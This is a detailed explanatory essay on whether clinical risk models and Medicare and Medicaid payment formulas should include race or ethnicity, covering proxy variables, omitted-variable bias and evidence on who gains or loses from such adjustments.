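Without race, the model missed far more recurrences in the minority groups than among White patients, and Khor and colleagues conclude that omitting race may worsen disparities in care. Their best evidence is that the model without race overestimated risk for the Black patients at lowest risk and underestimated it for those at highest risk. Including race nearly corrected both errors.

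The rest of their evidence is less convincing. The gap in missed recurrences between the best-served and worst-served groups shrank only from 8.9 to 7.6 percentage points, with wide margins of error, while the gap in false alarms grew from 5.6 to 17.8 points. The model's ability to rank patients also became more equal across groups, but mainly because it got worse for Black patients. Net benefit was higher without race for White patients, Black patients and the whole sample (65.4% without race against 64.6% with it).

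That last result seems to contradict the theorem. The difference may be chance, but there is also a good reason it could be real. The theorem's clinician knows the true risk in every group, whereas Khor and colleagues had to estimate it from a few hundred recurrences, fewer than a hundred of them in Black patients. Models with separate coefficients for each group, which need even more data, ranked patients worse than the model without race did. With much more data, race may help more reliably. In *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024), which covers 477,558 patients, leaving out ethnicity made the model underpredict diabetes risk in Asian and Black patients and reduced its usefulness for Asian patients.

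### Diagnosis and prognosis

The economist Anirban Basu distinguishes diagnostic from prognostic models in *Use of race in clinical algorithms* (2023). *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) defines a diagnostic model as one that estimates the probability that a patient has a disease now, and a prognostic model as one that estimates the probability of developing it later. The diabetes screening model is diagnostic, and the cancer recurrence model is prognostic.

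The distinction between prognostic and diagnostic models matters because a prognosis depends partly on future care. If a group's cancers return more often because its members get poor follow-up, a prognostic model includes the effect of that neglect in their predicted risk. The higher prediction helps them if it leads to more monitoring, but harms them if surgeons turn high-risk patients away, because past neglect then leads to further neglect. A diagnostic model predicts whether a patient already has a disease, which doesn't depend on later care, although neglect can still distort the data when patients aren't tested.

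Even for diagnosis, a fairer prediction doesn't necessarily make patients better off. Anderson and colleagues studied a calculator that estimates whether a feverish child under two has a urinary infection, which helps doctors decide whether to take urine with a catheter. The first version used race, age, sex and two facts about the fever. A later version replaced race with the duration of the fever and any earlier infections. It detected infections at more equal rates in Black and other children. It also changed the catheter advice for 34 of 112 Black children, mostly from no to yes, and for 43 of 180 others, mostly from yes to no. But when the researchers added up the expected costs of tests, treatment and missed infections, the average result was almost identical (0.9504 before and 0.9499 after, on a scale where higher is better), and the difference between the groups did not change significantly.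 Because the later version also added two variables, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing race.

### How far medicine has gone

Most recent decisions have gone against using race. By May 2026, according to Adibi and Sadatsafavi, medical societies had removed it from their tools for lung function, kidney function, heart disease risk and the chance of a vaginal birth after a caesarean. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* reports that the birth calculator performed as well as before when race was replaced with clinical facts such as chronic high blood pressure. A physician writes in Undark's *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026) that race-free heart risk equations became the standard in March 2026. In November, KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) described a growing number of specialties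 and institutions moving away from using race.

The change is incomplete, however. At least 42 clinical calculators still use race or ethnicity. Two medical societies kept it in their tools for chest surgery and bone fractures because they judged that removing it would make the tools too inaccurate for underserved groups. *From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026) reports that health systems have adopted the 2021 kidney equation unevenly. In June 2026, the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several pharmacy organizations were still urging its use in decisions about medication. The revised lung equations and the urinary infection calculator still use age and sex, and none of these reforms opposed demographic variables in general.

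### Do these arguments carry over to costs?

The proof that extra information cannot hurt the patient assumes that the decision maker shares the patient's goals. A health system that chooses patients for extra care may come close, though it may also want to save money. An insurer setting premiums does not share those goals. If it learns that a customer belongs to an age group, sex or ethnic group that costs $1,000 more, it has a reason to charge her $1,000 more, which does not improve her health. The theorem still holds in that case, but it only guarantees that the information won't hurt the insurer.

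Under capitation, the payer wants to give health plans no reason to avoid anyone. Doctors don't use the prediction to choose treatments, so the clinical argument for inclusion doesn't apply directly. Nor does the finding that better predictions bring only small benefits. In diabetes screening, most errors were harmless because they didn't change the decision. A payment formula has no cutoff, so every dollar of error in a group's average prediction becomes a dollar of error in the average payment for its members.

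The grading of dialysis clinics is a closer medical parallel. Medicare compares the number of deaths at each clinic with the number expected for its mix of patients. *Removing Race and Ethnicity From Dialysis Mortality Risk Adjustment Changes Facility Performance* (Xiao, 2026) describes a simulation that took race and ethnicity out of the calculation of expected deaths. This nearly eliminated the gap in average scores between social risk groups and changed the clinics' rankings, although no patient's treatment changed.

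Some objections to using race are weaker for a payment formula. A label that fits one person badly matters little to a large plan if it is right on average, and a doctor doesn't have to tick a box during an appointment. But Medicare's regression already overpredicts spending for Black beneficiaries, so an ethnicity term would probably give them a negative coefficient. Medicare publishes its coefficients, so a government table would then show a negative dollar amount beside the word "Black". People who worry about the authority of racial categories would have reason to object.

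When a model is used to choose patients for extra care, the most doubtful assumption is that the outcome it predicts is what matters to the patient. Manski and colleagues explicitly exclude cases where the outcome is only a stand-in, and spending is a stand-in for need. In the invented population from earlier, poor access to care holds down group B's spending, so a model that includes group membership predicts $5,000 for the ill members of A and $4,000 for the ill members of B. If a program has places for a fifth of the population and gives them to the patients with the highest predicted spending, the ill members of A fill every place, leaving none for B.

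Without the group marker, every ill person gets the same prediction. The predictions are less accurate, but if the program then draws lots among the ill, places go to the two groups in proportion to illness, so B, with 60% of the ill people, gets 60% of the places.

Whether a model uses race or ethnicity matters more when care is scarce. Coots and colleagues estimate that if only the riskiest half of Americans could get diabetes screening, using race would benefit minorities about ten times as much as it would without that limit, because the cutoff would exclude many people who clearly need the test. They predicted diabetes itself, confirmed in survey data whether or not a doctor had ever billed for it. If a program instead rations places by predicted spending, including ethnicity can harm a group that spends too little for its needs about as much as using race helps minorities in the screening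 example.

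## If ethnicity is left out, do other variables stand in for it?

Leaving ethnicity out of a cost model removes only part of its influence, because diagnoses, addresses and insurance histories differ between ethnic groups and capture some of the effect an ethnicity variable would have had. In Medicare's payment formula, the remaining variables capture too little of that effect to make each group's average predicted spending match its actual average. Age and sex are easier to infer from a medical record than ethnicity is.

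### What counts as a proxy

A proxy is a variable that carries information about an attribute left out of the model. In *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, law professors Prince and Schwarcz (2020) define proxy discrimination as a practice that looks neutral but disproportionately harms a protected group, and that is useful to a firm at least partly because of that disproportionate harm.

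The oldest form of this substitution is deliberate. When American laws in the mid-twentieth century forbade banks and insurers to discriminate by race, many companies instead refused to serve certain areas because most of the people living there were Black, a practice known as redlining.

A variable can also predict cost only because it reveals which group a person belongs to, even if nobody intends it to. Prince and Schwarcz imagine a life insurer whose model leads it to charge more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have access to tests for BRCA variants, which greatly raise the risk of some cancers. People who join probably have a family history of these cancers, so membership is a proxy for genetic risk. If the insurer knew each customer's genes, membership would add nothing to its predictions. The insurer may not know that its model uses membership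 in this way.

Black customers would probably pay more too, but membership is not a proxy for race in this example, because it would predict claims just as well if the insurer already knew everyone's race. Prince and Schwarcz treat this as ordinary disparate impact, meaning that a neutral practice disadvantages one group more but is useful for a reason other than its link to that group. Many diagnoses in a cost model work this way. Chen, Pierson and colleagues (2021) note in *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* that sickle cell disease is more common in Black patients and cystic fibrosis in White patients. Both diseases need treatment whatever the patient's race.

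An analyst can test whether a variable stands in for ethnicity by adding ethnicity to the model and checking how the variable's coefficient changes. The variable was only a proxy if its coefficient drops to zero, and it predicts cost in its own right if the coefficient doesn't change. Most variables will probably fall in between. An insurer with no data on ethnicity can't run this test.

### Proxies that nobody chose

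Prince and Schwarcz argue that machine learning will make unintended proxies much more common. A traditional analyst starts with a theory of what drives costs and chooses a short list of variables, which a regulator can check for obvious stand-ins such as ZIP codes. A machine-learning method searches thousands of variables and their combinations for anything that reduces prediction error, whatever the reason. If the law bars the use of an attribute that predicts cost, every variable that reveals the attribute becomes useful for predicting cost.

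If the obvious proxies are banned, a model can still use less obvious ones. The US law on genetic discrimination bars health insurers from using family history as well as genetic test results, but a model could still infer something about a person's genes from their shopping or web browsing. Similarly, a model without data on race or hairstyles could use purchases of hair products as a proxy for race.

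They call this substitution "virtually inevitable", but only when no permitted variable can capture the attribute's predictive power more directly. The gene for Huntington's disease is the clearest case, because nothing else predicts the disease nearly as well. Sex in car insurance is another, because young women drive more carefully on average than young men and insurers have had little direct data on how carefully anyone drives. Once tracking devices record sudden stops, sex and its proxies add less to a model's predictions. If an attribute is predictive only because of something easy to measure, a model may never use proxies for it.

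Other variables can probably replace ethnicity only in part. Some of what it stands in for, such as income, can in principle be measured. But *Disparities in Health Care Spending and Utilization* reports that Black Medicaid enrollees had lower spending than White enrollees even when the same professionals or institutions treated them, and that the gap persisted across ZIP codes with different levels of deprivation. A permitted variable that explains the whole gap would be hard to find.

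Better data wouldn't necessarily help the group either. Suppose members of the invented group B spend less because they live far from a clinic. A model that included each person's distance from a clinic wouldn't need a proxy for ethnicity, but it would still predict $1,000 less for B. If a health system used those predictions to choose patients for extra care, members of B would lose their places just as they do when the model includes ethnicity.

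Calling proxies "inevitable" also leaves open how strong they will be. Prince and Schwarcz reason from how these methods work and do not test a cost model. Even a true ethnicity marker would barely raise R² in Medicare's regression. An imperfect stand-in would usually add less, so a method that discards weak variables might drop it.

### How illness comes to carry B's lower spending

When an analyst leaves an attribute out of an ordinary regression, the coefficients of any correlated variables change to make up for it, so those variables can become proxies even if no one intended it. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (Pope and Sydnor, 2011) applies the idea to prices and eligibility rules that leave out race, sex or age.

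Suppose that spending, y, follows this rule:

y = a + bx + cg

Here x is 1 for an ill person and 0 for a healthy one, and g is 1 for a member of B and 0 for a member of A. The coefficient c is the difference in spending between members of B and A in the same health. If the analyst drops g, the model can only estimate it from x:

estimated g = d₀ + d₁x

The first term, d₀, is B's share of healthy people, and d₁ is how much larger B's share is among ill people. Putting this estimate in place of g gives the regression without the marker:

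predicted y = (a + cd₀) + (b + cd₁)x

Leaving out ethnicity changes the coefficient for illness from b to b + cd₁. The bias, cd₁, is zero if the groups spend the same amount when equally healthy (c = 0) or are equally likely to be ill (d₁ = 0).

In the invented population, neither is true. The groups are the same size, and 40% of A and 60% of B are ill, so B makes up 40% of healthy people and 60% of ill people. Without the marker, the best prediction for each state of health is the average across both groups:

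| | From A | From B | Average spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 60% at $2,000 | 40% at $1,000 | $1,600 |
| Ill | 40% at $5,000 | 60% at $4,000 | $4,400 |

With ethnicity, the model predicts $2,000, plus $3,000 if the person is ill, minus $1,000 if they are in B. Without ethnicity, it therefore predicts $1,600, plus $2,800 if the person is ill. The formula gives the same numbers, because $2,000 − $1,000 × 0.4 is $1,600 and $3,000 − $1,000 × 0.2 is $2,800.

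Illness still adds $3,000 to spending in both groups. The coefficient on illness is $200 too low because ill people are more likely to belong to B, and so to have poor access to care. This also lowers the predictions for ill members of A by $200, even though their access is fine.

### How much of the difference comes back?

In this example, the biased coefficient for illness brings back only $40, or 4%, of the $1,000 difference between the groups. B has 20 percentage points more ill people than A, so with no group marker and illness at its true cost of $3,000, the average prediction for B would be $600 higher than for A. With illness at $2,800, it is $560 higher.

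Illness also explains 4% of the variation in group membership. In a linear regression that leaves out the marker, the share of the difference that the other inputs recover always equals r, the share of the marker's variation that they explain. The other 96% of the difference remains as a $960 gap between the two groups' average errors.

An address can be a much stronger stand-in for ethnicity. Suppose half the population lives in areas where 90% of people belong to B, half lives in areas where 10% do, and the area itself affects neither health nor spending. A regression on illness and area would subtract about $788 from the prediction for anyone in a mostly-B area, which would restore about 65% of the difference between the groups. It would also be wrong about many individuals, because it would lower the prediction for members of A who live in mostly-B areas but not for members of B who live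 elsewhere.

For Medicare, the remaining errors are evidence that r is well below 100%. If the 86 disease categories and the counties in the regression by Reitsma and colleagues identified ethnicity completely, every ethnic group's average error would be close to zero. But the regression overpredicts by $1,513 for Asian and Pacific Islander beneficiaries, $1,088 for Hispanic beneficiaries and $691 for Black beneficiaries. *Risk Adjustment And Promoting Health Equity In Population-Based Payment* (2023) also found that Medicare's risk adjustment overpredicts for Black and Hispanic beneficiaries, by $376 to $1,264.

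These errors don't show how much of the cost difference between ethnic groups the other variables already capture. The $820 gap between the errors for Black and White beneficiaries could be the whole difference, with proxies capturing none of it, or half of a $1,640 difference, with diagnoses and counties capturing the rest. Finding out would require refitting the regression with an ethnicity marker and looking at its coefficient.

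A single adjustment for each ethnic group would change the prediction by the same amount for everyone in the group, but prediction errors vary within groups. Avalere Health's *Assessing the MA Risk-Adjustment Model’s Accuracy Among Subpopulations* found that Medicare's formula underpredicts costs for Black and Hispanic enrollees with five or more of the conditions it lists and overpredicts them for those with fewer.

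A variable can look like a strong proxy for ethnicity but recover almost none of the spending difference when ethnicity is left out. Medicare's formula includes whether a person first qualified through disability. In Reitsma and colleagues' data, 14.8% of Black beneficiaries and 7.2% of White beneficiaries did. But most people who qualified that way are White. Black beneficiaries make up 10.8% of them and 5.1% of everyone else, so d₁ is 0.057. If Black beneficiaries spent $820 less than others with the same recorded characteristics, leaving out ethnicity would lower the disability coefficient by about $47, ignoring the other inputs. This would recover about 0.4% of the $820 difference.

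A model's overall accuracy doesn't show whether other variables are standing in for ethnicity. The race-free calculator for vaginal birth after a caesarean is as accurate overall as the older version, but Coots, Linn and colleagues point out in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* that its developers did not report accuracy for each ethnic group. The clinical variables that replaced race may be standing in for it, or they may have left errors for each group that the overall figure doesn't show.

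### Guessing ethnicity from medical records

Another approach is to train a model to predict ethnicity itself. Kim, Gao and Rzhetsky (*RIDDLE*, 2018) did this with hospital records of more than 1.5 million patients in Chicago and New York. They gave a neural network each patient's age, sex and medical codes, about 15,000 inputs, and had it sort patients into White, Black, Hispanic and Other. Insurers receive the same kind of codes in claims.

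The network predicted the correct ethnic group for 66.8% of patients. Always guessing "Other" would have been correct for 53.2%, so using the records eliminated slightly less than a third of the errors. Given one patient from a group and one from outside it, the network assigned the group's member the higher probability of belonging to it about 83% of the time, averaged across the four groups. Medical codes evidently contain a lot of information about ethnicity, but not enough to identify each person's group reliably.

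As a doctor would expect, sickle cell anemia pointed to Black and Hispanic patients, and Lyme disease to White patients. But the most informative codes included high blood pressure, abdominal pain, back pain and routine checkups. Irregular heartbeat and prostate tumors pointed to White patients. Kim and colleagues link this to differences in lifespan, since these are mostly diseases of old age.

Deleting 30% of the entries at random reduced accuracy only to 64.3%. The information is spread over many codes, which supports Prince and Schwarcz's view that banning a few obvious proxies achieves little. Random deletion doesn't fully test that view, because it doesn't target the most informative codes.

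Neighborhood data can help predict race or ethnicity for some groups but is nearly useless for others. *Handling Missing Race and Ethnicity in an EHR-Based Study* (Li, Mosaddegh and colleagues, 2026) used age, sex, type of insurance and census data to predict the race and ethnicity of children treated for staph infections in Atlanta. The best method was right about race (Black, White or Other) for 83.9% of the children in the test. When predicting separately whether children were Hispanic, the methods were right for 87% to 91% of them, mainly because most were not Hispanic. The methods identified only 16% to 33% of the Hispanic children.

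Insurers also hold members' names, which can be used to infer ethnicity. *Racial and Ethnic Differences in Out-of-Pocket Spending for Maternity Care* used data from a large Massachusetts insurer that had self-reported ethnicity for only 19% of members, and inferred the rest mainly from names and addresses. A payment formula doesn't need names, so they can be left out without loss.

A health system that selects patients for extra care may have more detailed records than an insurer, including vital signs and scans. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues found in *Bias in vital signs* (2025) that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone. *Demographic Predictability in 3D CT Foundation Embeddings* (2024) found that sex and age could be predicted very accurately, and race less accurately, from the numbers an AI model used to summarize chest scans.

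Claims also contain clues to a patient's sex and age. A pregnancy code reveals sex, and Medicare enrollment shows that a patient is at least 65, unless they qualified through disability. But many women have no pregnancy code, and Medicare's older members range from 65 to past 95. Diagnoses narrow the age range further. If an insurer left age and sex out of a model that sets premiums, other variables would probably stand in for them better than for ethnicity.

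### Predicted catastrophes and minority neighborhoods

Maisog, Li and colleagues (2019) checked whether their risk scores for high-cost patients varied with the ethnic makeup of an area. In *Using massive health insurance claims data to predict very high-cost claimants*, they used the claims of 48 million people to predict who would cost more than $250,000 in the next year, so that care managers could step in early. Only 0.16% of members reach that level, but they account for about 9% of costs.

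Maisog and colleagues worried that the model might miss such patients in minority populations. They averaged its scores in each ZIP code and compared the averages with the minority share of residents. The average scores rose with the minority share, which explained 47% of their variation between ZIP codes. But average medical costs fell slightly, by $1.60 for each additional percentage point of minority residents. They concluded that there was no evidence of underprediction.

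This is some reassurance that lower average spending did not simply lower the scores in minority areas. But it is weak evidence about accuracy, because average cost is the wrong measure for a model that predicts rare, very large bills. A better check would compare the predicted and actual numbers of people with costs above $250,000 in each area.

The 47% is also an imperfect measure of substitution. The model's candidate inputs included census data on minority status, poverty, housing and English-speaking ability, so the scores may reflect ethnic makeup directly, or poverty, or illness. Averaging over a ZIP code also cancels out most differences between individuals, so a strong pattern across areas doesn't mean that someone could infer a person's ethnicity from her score.

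The same model shows how another variable can stand in for a deleted one. Its three most important inputs were age, a recent rise in costs, and life expectancy from actuarial tables. Life expectancy depends mainly on age, so deleting the age variable would leave most of the information about age in the model.

### The cost of deleting every correlated variable

A cautious analyst might remove every variable that correlates with ethnicity. In the invented population, that means removing illness, so the model would predict $3,000 for everyone and R² would fall from 89.1% to zero. This would remove a $200 error in the estimated cost of illness, but it would also remove the other $2,800 of that estimate.

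A health plan paid this way would lose $2,000 a year on each ill member of A and $1,000 on each ill member of B, so it would have good reason to avoid ill people in both groups. The average payment for members of B, the sicker group, would also fall from $3,280 to $3,000.

The same would happen with sickle cell disease. If a payment formula dropped the diagnosis because it can stand in for ethnicity, plans would receive nothing extra for treating the disease and would have a reason to turn away patients who have it, most of whom are Black.

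Deleting a variable makes more sense for something like hair products, which presumably doesn't help predict health once ethnicity is known. Diagnoses and addresses are harder to handle because they help predict costs in their own right but also indicate ethnicity. Pope and Sydnor propose a way to remove the proxy effect and keep the rest of the information, which they find preserves more accuracy than banning the contested variables.

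## Who gains and who loses when a payment formula includes ethnicity?

Adding ethnicity to Medicare's payment formula would make it more accurate, but it would cut what private plans receive for their Black, Hispanic and Asian members. Plans would receive more for White and Native American members, and total payments would stay about the same. It is harder to establish whether patients would gain or lose, because Medicare pays the plan, and the plan decides how much to spend on each member.

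The invented groups A and B show the transfer. Members of B are sicker, but poor access to care holds down their spending.

| | Actual spending | Payment without ethnicity | Payment with ethnicity | Spending if everyone had A's access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | $3,200 | $2,720 | $3,200 | $3,200 |
| Group B | $2,800 | $3,280 | $2,800 | $3,800 |

Without ethnicity in the formula, a plan makes $480 a year on the average member of B and loses $480 on the average member of A. Adding ethnicity brings both figures to zero, so the plan no longer has a financial reason to prefer one group. But it also removes money that could pay for some of B's missing care. If the plan receives $3,280 for the average member of B, it can spend up to $480 more on each of them, perhaps on a clinic closer to their homes, before it loses money on the group. Once ethnicity lowers the payment to $2,800, any extra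 spending causes a loss. Neither payment covers the $3,800 that the average member of B would cost with A's access.

### What Medicare pays above past spending

Michael McWilliams of Harvard and four co-authors measured this transfer for real patients in *Risk Adjustment And Promoting Health Equity In Population-Based Payment*. They used claims from random 20% samples of people in traditional Medicare and answers to a Medicare survey, both from 2012 to 2017. They compared people with the same age, sex, county and recorded diagnoses. Black beneficiaries cost $574 a year less than White beneficiaries, and Hispanic beneficiaries $1,462 less, according to McNulty (2023) in *Adding Social Factors to Risk Adjustment Not Enough to Reach Health Equity*.

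A formula without ethnicity makes the same prediction for White, Black and Hispanic beneficiaries whose other characteristics match. Most beneficiaries are White, so the prediction is close to White spending, at $198 below it on average. It is $376 too high for Black beneficiaries ($574 − $198) and $1,264 too high for Hispanic beneficiaries ($1,462 − $198). If CMS added ethnicity, plans would lose those extra amounts.

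In the survey, Black and Hispanic respondents reported worse general health, worse mental health and more difficulty with daily activities than White respondents, even after risk adjustment. This contradicts the explanation that their spending is lower because they are healthier. People may rate the same health differently, but reports of difficulty with daily activities depend less on opinion. Tradeoffs' *How a Medicare Payment Fix Could Worsen Disparities* suggests that people in poor health might still use less care for reasons including distrust of doctors, discrimination, inflexible jobs and lack of transport.

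McWilliams's team concludes that predicting spending accurately is the wrong goal, because a payment that exactly matches past spending gives a plan only enough money to provide the same care as before. The team wants Medicare to pay more than current spending for groups with worse access to care, and less than current spending for others. Leaving ethnicity out of the formula already does some of this unintentionally.

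Other disadvantaged groups benefit less from the accident. People without a high school diploma cost only $85 less than better-educated people in the same county, and spending is $68 lower for each 30-point rise in a neighborhood's deprivation score. Former CMS officials have proposed basing part of plans' payments on such social factors, because plans can exaggerate a member's diagnoses more easily than a member's schooling. Tradeoffs warns that the proposal could reduce payments for the people it seems designed to help.

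The accident also gives less help to accountable care organizations whose spending targets depend on their own past spending. If their patients have always used too little care, their targets start low whether or not the risk formula includes ethnicity. RevCycleIntelligence's *Should Population-Based Payments Account for Social Risk Factors?* reports that the team's proposals would require Medicare to move away from such targets.

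An ethnicity factor might also become larger over time. *Trends in Racial Disparities in Healthcare Expenditures Among Senior Medicare Fee-for-service Enrollees* found that Black beneficiaries' adjusted spending stayed about 10% below White beneficiaries' from 2007 to 2020, while the gap grew from 7% to 30% for Hispanic beneficiaries and from 13% to 48% for Asian beneficiaries. The 30% and 48% figures look too high, perhaps because the pandemic disrupted care in 2020. The prediction errors that Reitsma and colleagues found for 2019 imply gaps of only about 14% for Hispanic beneficiaries and 19% for Asian beneficiaries.

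### Lower spending at the same clinics

In Medicaid, where most enrollees are much younger than in Medicare, Black patients also cost less than White patients with similar records. *Disparities in Health Care Spending and Utilization*, which shares two authors with the Medicare study, covers 1,966,689 Black and White enrollees in three unnamed Southern or Midwestern states in 2016. Nearly all were in private plans that the states paid to manage their care. The table shows how much lower average spending was for Black enrollees than for White enrollees.

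| Characteristics taken into account | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, reason for eligibility and ZIP code | $620 | $518 |
| The same, plus 141 indicators of illness | $413 | $293 |
| The same, plus the usual source of care | $317 | $256 |

The last row compares patients who got most of their care from the same professional or institution. About three-quarters of the adult gap remains, so most of it doesn't come from Black and White patients using different clinics. But two patients of the same large institution may still see different doctors.

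Prescription drugs account for $225 of the remaining $317. Black adults with diabetes filled about 117 fewer diabetes prescriptions per 100 patients each year than comparable White adults. Medicaid enrollees pay little or nothing for care, so the cost to patients probably isn't the main reason.

Black enrollees have lower spending, and they seem to be missing some useful care. Only 12% of Black adults with opioid addiction received medication for it, compared with 29% of White adults, and Black adults made 23% more avoidable emergency visits after adjustment for health. But Black women were more likely than White women to get breast and cervical cancer screening. Some of the spending gap may also come from White enrollees getting unnecessary care.

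The researchers also predicted each person's spending from age, sex, eligibility and illness, but not race. They sorted people into 50 bands by predicted spending and compared the actual spending of Black and White enrollees within each band. Black enrollees cost less at nearly every level. A plan paid the predicted amounts would therefore usually make more money on a Black member than on a White member with the same risk score.

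Even so, the payment may be too low for the person's illness. Black enrollees see doctors less often, so their records probably omit more of their illnesses. Low spending also reduces what the formula pays for diseases common in the group, as it does for illness in the invented population.

### Richer children can cost more

Adjusting for income can also move money away from poorer patients. In *Socioeconomic Background and Commercial Health Plan Spending*, Chien, Newhouse and colleagues (2017) studied 1.18 million privately insured people under 20 in Massachusetts. After the usual risk adjustment, spending was 7.8% higher for each standard deviation increase in the socioeconomic level of the area where a person lived.

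Children from richer areas made 25% more outpatient visits a year than children from poorer areas, and each visit cost 8% more. Poorer children's higher emergency spending did not make up the difference. A formula that included this pattern would pay about 16% more for a child from an area one standard deviation richer than average than for a child with the same medical record from an area one standard deviation poorer than average. Insurers would have less reason to avoid richer children, but less money would go to those caring for poorer children, who are at greater risk of bad health.

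A national survey supports the Massachusetts results. In *Neighborhood context and children's health care utilization and health outcomes*, children in the neighborhoods with the fewest opportunities were the least likely to be in very good health but had the lowest spending. *Socio-economic determinants of healthcare costs in early life* found the reverse in the Netherlands, where median costs were €73 a year higher for children in the poorest fifth of families than in the richest fifth. The Dutch figures aren't adjusted for illness, so a formula that includes diagnoses might already cover some of the difference. Still, a government can't assume that an income adjustment will help the poor without checking whose care costs more in its own system.

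### The case for accurate payments

In a fixed budget, overpaying for one group means underpaying for another. White beneficiaries are too numerous for most Medicare plans to avoid, and the $198 shortfall is small. American Indian and Alaska Native beneficiaries are worse off. They make up less than 1% of beneficiaries, so a plan can easily do without them, and Avalere Health calculates that the formula used in 2023 predicted only 93% of their costs. It predicted 101% of costs for Black beneficiaries, 109% for Hispanic beneficiaries and 125% for Asian and Pacific Islander beneficiaries. An ethnicity factor would raise the payment for American Indian and Alaska Native members and give plans more reason to enroll them.

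The present overpayments don't follow need very closely either. In the data that Reitsma and colleagues used, Native American, Black and Asian beneficiaries had the same average age, 74.3, but 3.8% of Native American beneficiaries died during the year, compared with 3.5% of Black and 2.3% of Asian beneficiaries. Yet the formula underpaid for the Native American group and overpaid most for the Asian group, though death rates are only a rough measure of need.

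Plans can also have reason to avoid some patients in a group, which the group's average doesn't show. Avalere found that the formula underpredicted costs for Black patients with eight of the ten most common conditions. For those with heart failure, it predicted 91% of actual costs. A plan could profit from healthy Black members while losing money on sick ones. A negative factor for all Black members would increase those losses by lowering payments.

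Avalere's overall figure of 101% also suggests a smaller overpayment for Black beneficiaries than the $376 in the McWilliams study. One possible reason is that McWilliams's team compared people within the same county, and Black beneficiaries may live in more expensive counties. Medicare sets its base payments by county, so the within-county comparison is probably closer to the incentive a plan faces.

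Texas provides the most worrying evidence of what can happen when payments ignore a cost difference between ethnic groups. In the 1990s, the state moved Medicaid patients into competing private plans, one group of counties at a time. For births in the same area, plans received the same payment for Black and Hispanic infants, although hospital charges were over 80% higher for Black infants. *Does Managed Care Widen Infant Health Disparities?* (Kuziemko, Meckel and Rossin-Slater, 2017) uses records of 2.8 million births to compare outcomes before and after each county's switch. Mortality rose by 15% among children of US-born Black mothers and fell by 22% among children of US-born Hispanic mothers.

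Their preferred explanation is that plans learn which patients are expensive after those patients join. A plan can then give cheaper patients good care so they stay, and neglect expensive ones so they move to a competitor. Texas made this easier by letting mothers change plans even during pregnancy. The records offer some evidence that Black mothers' prenatal care got worse relative to Hispanic mothers', but these results are less precise than those for mortality.

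Kuziemko and colleagues stress that they could observe little of what the plans did. Two earlier studies of a similar switch in California found no evidence that plans favored lower-cost patients, perhaps because the states' programs differed. The harm in Texas seems to have lasted, however. *Early Life Health Conditions and Racial Gaps in Education* (Ballis, 2024) links the Texas switch to worse cognitive and behavioral outcomes for Black children later in life.

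The Texas payment for a birth reflected neither the mother's ethnicity nor her health, so the study doesn't show what happens when a formula includes diagnoses and omits only ethnicity. Texas could have paid more for high-risk pregnancies without mentioning ethnicity. But low birth weight depends partly on prenatal care, so a supplement for small babies could reward a plan for providing poor care. A payment based on the mother's ethnicity avoids this problem because a plan can't change her ethnicity.

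### Do patients get the extra money?

An overpayment helps patients only if plans spend it on them. Cabral, Geruso and Mahoney (2018), in *Do Larger Health Insurance Subsidies Benefit Patients or Producers?*, studied a change in the law that raised payments to some Medicare Advantage plans. Plans passed on 45% of the increase as lower premiums and another 9% as better benefits. The share that went to lower premiums was 74% in the most competitive markets and 13% in the least competitive, which suggests that plans keep more of the money when they have few rivals.

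If the same averages applied to the $376 overpayment for a Black member, about $169 would go to lower premiums and $34 to better benefits. That member wouldn't receive all of it, because a Medicare Advantage plan can't charge Black members a lower premium than White members, so any reduction goes to everyone in the plan. To direct the money to Black members, a plan has to offer something that appeals particularly to them, such as clinics in their neighborhoods.

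Members don't necessarily get more care when their plans offer extra benefits. Medicare pays private plans rebates, which reached nearly $20 billion in 2022, and *Enrollment Patterns of Medicare Advantage Beneficiaries by Dental, Vision, and Hearing Benefits* explains that plans must use them for extra benefits or to lower what members pay. But Cai, Iyengar and colleagues (2025), in *Use and Costs of Supplemental Benefits in Medicare Advantage, 2017-2021*, found that members of private plans used about as much dental, vision and hearing care as people in traditional Medicare, although more of them had coverage for it. Many of the members with coverage didn't know they had it.

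The results for minority patients are not encouraging either. *Dental Coverage and Care When Transitioning From Medicaid to Medicare* found no significant difference in dental visits between private plans and traditional Medicare for either Black or Hispanic people. The formula overpays most for Hispanic and Asian people, but *Medicare Advantage prior-authorizations are linked to racial disparities* (Jones, Benyamine and colleagues, 2025) found that members of these two groups in private plans were less likely to receive home health care in their last year of life than their counterparts in traditional Medicare.

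The findings on primary care look better. In *Senior-Focused Primary Care Organizations Increase Access For Medicare Advantage Members*, Swankoski, Sutherland and colleagues studied 462,872 members of plans run by the insurer Humana in 2021. Some belonged to clinics that treat almost only older people and get most of their income from capitation payments. Black patients at these clinics had 39% more primary care visits than similar Black patients elsewhere, while White patients had 7% more than similar White patients elsewhere. Black patients made up 30% of the clinics' members, compared with 19% at other practices.

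We would expect this pattern if overpayments led clinics to compete for Black patients. But the clinics also had another reason to see patients more often, because each visit is a chance to record more diagnoses, which raises future payments. Swankoski and colleagues could not separate the two motives. They also could not rule out that healthier patients chose these clinics, although healthier people would normally make fewer visits. When they compared the clinics only with other practices that shared financial risk with Humana, the overall difference in visits shrank to 10% and was no longer statistically significant. Most of the researchers worked for Humana, and McWilliams was a co-author.

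The evidence suggests that overpaying for patients whom the health system has underserved can draw clinics to them, but much of the extra money may go to profits or to other members. Removing the overpayment would weaken that incentive without giving the underserved patients anything in return.

### Paying more on purpose

A government can spend more on underserved patients without relying on an accidental overpayment. McWilliams's team suggests adding money after the formula makes its predictions, or raising the payment for diseases common in the groups the government wants to help. The team also favors payments to whole areas. A supplement for each patient gives a plan a reason to compete for that patient, but the plan first needs nearby doctors in its network. Extra money for the area may persuade the plan to add them.

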